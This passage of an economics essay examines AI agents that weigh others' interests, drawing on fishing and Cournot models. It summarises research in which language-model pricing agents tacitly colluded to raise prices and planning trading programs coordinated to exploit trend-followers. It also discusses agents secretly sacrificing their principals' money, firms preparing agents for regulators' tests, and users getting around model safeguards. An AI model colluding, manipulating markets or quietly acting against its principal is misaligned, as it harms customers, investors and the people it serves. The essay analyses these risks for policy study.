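The outcome is less bleak on Pigou's two roads, one of which always takes an hour while the other gets slower with traffic. If a tenth of the drivers have considerate agents that send them down the first road, their trip still takes an hour, and everyone else's drops to 54 minutes. No selfish drivers take their place on the second road, because they were all on it already. Chen and colleagues proved a more general result for drivers who each choose one of several parallel roads. If half the drivers are fully altruistic and the rest selfish, the worst possible ratio of actual to ideal travel time falls from 4/3 to 1.2. Still, in the two-road example, each considerate agent's client could save six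 minutes by switching to a selfish agent.

### Competition between agents

A principal choosing between the two kinds of agent for the fishing ground earns more with the selfish one. Against nine selfish agents, a selfish agent earns $100 and an agent with λ = 1 earns nothing. The incentive to choose a selfish agent is even stronger when the other nine are considerate. The selfish agent fishes for 55 days, the other nine stay at home because the ground has reached its ideal level of use, and the selfish agent's principal collects the entire $3,025. Nothing is wasted, but the other nine principals have no income and therefore a reason to replace their agents.

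Principals may even prefer an agent that dislikes the others' success. Kockesen, Ok and Sethi's *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* identifies a class of games in which players who care about doing better than the others earn more than players who care only about their own payoff. In the fishing example, a lone agent with a λ of −1 would fish for 55 days whatever the others did. Its nine selfish rivals would cut back to 5.5 days each, and its principal would earn $302.50 while each of theirs earned $30.25. As with Fershtman and Judd's aggressive managers, this works only if the rivals can tell what the agent's preferences are. The considerate agent's principal, by contrast, loses whether or not anybody notices the agent's restraint.

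Selfishness is less of an advantage when agents can choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models which preferences spread when people pick their partners. It finds that selfish types lose out if selfish play cannot reach the efficient outcome. Types that maximise their joint payoff, but only with their own kind, pair up and do better. It also finds that a simple mixture of selfish and efficient preferences, which is what a λ between 0 and 1 amounts to, can fail just as selfishness does. Partner choice also requires some way to exclude selfish agents, which is not always possible. For example, a fund can choose its broker but not who else holds the same shares.

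### Making restraint general

Most people get their AI agents from a handful of developers, so they could in principle give nearly all agents the same weight λ. Adoption would never be complete, and how much the gap matters depends on the weight the developers choose. The table shows each user's income on the fishing ground.

| λ of the considerate agents | All ten are considerate | Eight are considerate, two selfish | One is considerate, nine selfish |
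|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $162 | Considerate: $124; selfish: $264 | Considerate: $12 |
| 0.25 | $224 | Considerate: $111; selfish: $610 | Considerate: $0 |
| 0.5 | $277 | Considerate: $0; selfish: $1,344 | Considerate: $0 |
| 1 | $302.50 | Considerate: $0; selfish: $1,344 | Considerate: $0 |

If eight of ten agents give others' interests a weight of 0.1 or 0.25, their principals still get more than the $100 they would get if every agent were selfish. The principals of the two selfish agents get even more, but the other eight are still better off with the standard than without it. If the weight is 0.5 or more, those eight get nothing. So a developer that expects some holdouts should pick a small weight, although a large one would be better if everybody adopted it.

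A trading firm that wanted an agent with no concern for others could probably get one if it accepted slightly older technology. Models that anyone can download and modify may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to Breeden, and users can get around their safeguards. Developers that agreed among themselves to make their customers' agents less aggressive toward one another might also face questions from competition authorities.

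A government could require by law that agents give weight to other people's losses, but checking that firms complied would be harder than counting fishing days. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people can neither fully specify an AI agent's objectives in human terms nor verify them from outside, so misalignment may go undetected. If so, a rule about an agent's goals is nearly unenforceable. This may be too pessimistic. A regulator could at least test how an agent trades off its client's profit against other people's losses, though a firm could prepare its agent for the test.

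*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety should rest on rules outside the agent. It proposes a public map of who may act, what monitors can observe and which actions carry penalties, so that complying is each agent's best response whatever it wants. This avoids the problem of the lone considerate agent, because the rules bind everyone in the system. But if the penalties are right, they already deter the harms that λ was meant to prevent. Built-in concern would then be useful mainly for harms that the rules miss or that monitors can't see.

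Some principals do care about other people, and a loyal agent should act on that concern. For a fisher who values the other nine users' income as much as their own, staying at home is a good way to help. It gives the others $189, whereas fishing as usual and handing over the $100 would give them $100.

A principal can also have a financial reason to care about others. An investor who owns shares in several competing companies loses money when one of them hurts the others. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, modelled firms that give weight to rivals' profits for this reason. In their model, these firms do more research and produce more if a firm's research also greatly benefits its rivals, but they do less of both if it benefits rivals little, which hurts customers. Whether it is good for an agent to give weight to others' interests therefore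 depends on whose interests it considers.

### Whose costs count

In Cournot's version of the fishing model, ten selfish firms with the same numbers sell 100 units at $10 above cost. If each firm's agent has a λ of 1 on the other firms' profits, they sell 55 units at $55 above cost. The firms' joint profit rises by $2,025, but their customers lose $3,487.50. An agent that cared equally about the customers would want the firms to sell 110 units at cost. The same amount of concern can therefore lower or raise output, depending on whether it covers only the other firms or the customers too.

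In the example of the ten funds, an agent's decision also depends on whose interests it counts. An agent that counts the other nine funds' losses will hold the asset, but one that also counts the gains of whoever buys it at the lower price will sell, unless it expects that price to do further damage. A "public policy objective" for trading agents would have to specify whose interests count, and "don't hurt other traders" would be a poor rule because it ignores the buyers' gains.

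Agents that cared about their competitors would deliberately keep prices above competitive levels, as some pricing software already does out of self-interest. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices and to punish rivals that undercut them. Sceptics replied that such programs take a very long time to train and that competitors could easily exploit them.

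In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running GPT-4, an already trained language model, in the same kind of market, where each set one firm's price for 300 periods. If a unit costs $1 to make, two firms that each maximise single-period profit charge about $1.47 in this market, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not talk. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate.

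The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and a few words in their instructions affected how far above. A compliance officer could read either of the two versions without noticing anything wrong. One told the agents not to take actions "which undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were higher under the first version, and profits came close to what a monopolist would have made.

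Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason. The agents wrote plans for themselves after each period, and when they mentioned price wars, they nearly always aimed to avoid one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. The fishers who hold back for fear of retaliation follow the same logic, but here the restraint comes at customers' expense. The results held up with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

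In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several products, as in Cournot's model, divided the market between them. But collusion is not inevitable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a new price each period and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods let prices drift towards cost when they faced agents of the same kind. When agents of the two types competed with each other, one often set a high price and the other stayed just below it, with both prices well above cost.

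Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and they conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of the cause. Their findings also give firms a reason to adopt such agents, which earned more than standard learning programs, largely because those programs take so long to learn. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. However, none of these experiments shows how those tools affect actual fares.

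### Traders that exploit trend-followers

A less familiar example comes from financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who receive private information about an asset's value. If each trades on it as aggressively as possible, their trades move the price and reduce one another's profits. A cartel would trade less aggressively. When the researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, the programs ended up behaving close to the way a cartel would, without any agreement.

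*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways that trading programs learn to collude. When there is little random trading in the market, the programs learn that an aggressive trade will push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When there is a lot of random trading, they give up aggressive trades after a few bad results, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". At levels of random trading between these two, the collusion largely disappears. Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative and make it harder for other investors to trade.

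In a second study, the programs could plan. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market that also contains trend-followers, who buy because the price has been rising. Good news might raise an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together and push the price to $110, the trend-followers push it to $115, and the speculators sell to them before it falls back to $105. People would find this hard to coordinate without talking, because once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. It is also hard to punish whoever failed to help if the bubble never forms. The planning programs overcame both obstacles where trend-following was strong. In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented the research to a general audience as a warning about the manipulation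 of trend-followers.

Much of what the trend-followers lose goes to the speculators. The wider cost comes from less stable prices, which can force indebted investors to sell. The victims might well include other AI agents, such as Lopez-Lira's momentum traders. If a designer made the speculators' programs care about one another, the scheme would become easier to sustain, whereas making them care about the trend-followers would end it.

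Goldstein thinks these results should carry over to real markets fairly well, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. That is a fair point about Q-learning, but the simulated investors around the programs are much simpler than real ones, who might stop following trends after losing money a few times. Goldstein's legal point seems stronger. Regulators usually look for communication or intent before acting against collusion, and these programs colluded without either.

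### Loyalty

Even if an agent considers the right people and gives their interests only modest weight, it is troubling for it to give away its principal's money. The lone considerate agent on the fishing ground gives up its principal's entire income of $100 so that strangers can earn $189 more. A person may do that with their own money, but an employee who did it with an employer's money without asking would be fired. A client who had been promised a loyal agent could fairly call the agent's sacrifice deception.

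People do accept some limits on an agent's loyalty. Nobody expects a lawyer to forge evidence for a client, and developers already train their models to refuse to lie or commit crimes for users. But those limits rule out particular actions, and a client can know them in advance. A weight on other people's payoffs has no such boundary, because its effect depends on how many other people there are. Among 1,001 users, even a seemingly negligible λ of one thousandth would make a lone agent stop fishing, and its principal would lose the entire catch.

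A cap on how much an agent may sacrifice its principal's interests would remove the worst cases. If one of the ten selfish agents fishes for nine days instead of ten and nobody reacts, its principal loses $1 and the other principals gain $90 in total. If the other agents see this and fish more, its principal loses $9 and the other principals gain $18 in total. Many clients would agree to the first trade and some to the second. Clients would probably also have no reason to object to Kohli's staggered sales and varied risk checks, which had no measurable cost.

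For larger sacrifices, the agent could ask its principal. A fund manager who learns that a sale will gain the client $2 million and cost other funds $9 million can at least make an informed decision. Most would presumably tell the agent to sell, and many have a legal duty to put their clients first. Asking respects the principal but leaves most of the externality in place. The agent might do better to ask whether it may hold back on the condition that enough other agents do the same. A purely selfish principal could agree to that if the agents had some way to verify and enforce the deal.

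Someone also has to choose how much weight an agent gives to other people's interests. If the developer chooses, a private company decides how much of its customers' money goes to benefit strangers, which is close to the kind of power OpenAI has said it doesn't want. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement for coordinating people lasts only as long as they accept it, and that people resist, evade or leave it when they have had no say. In a market for agents, customers can leave by choosing another model.

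A legislature would have a better claim to decide, and it could bind everyone, but it would still have to choose between conflicting public aims. An agent that avoids selling into a falling market keeps prices steadier, but it also delays the effect of bad news on prices, so people who buy in the meantime pay too much. A government that needs money might cite "financial stability" as a reason to make everyone's agents hold on to its bonds. Principals can see what they pay in tax and vote against whoever imposed it, but most would never notice a weight given to public aims inside an agent's goal. Such a weight would therefore be easy to introduce, and it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for it.
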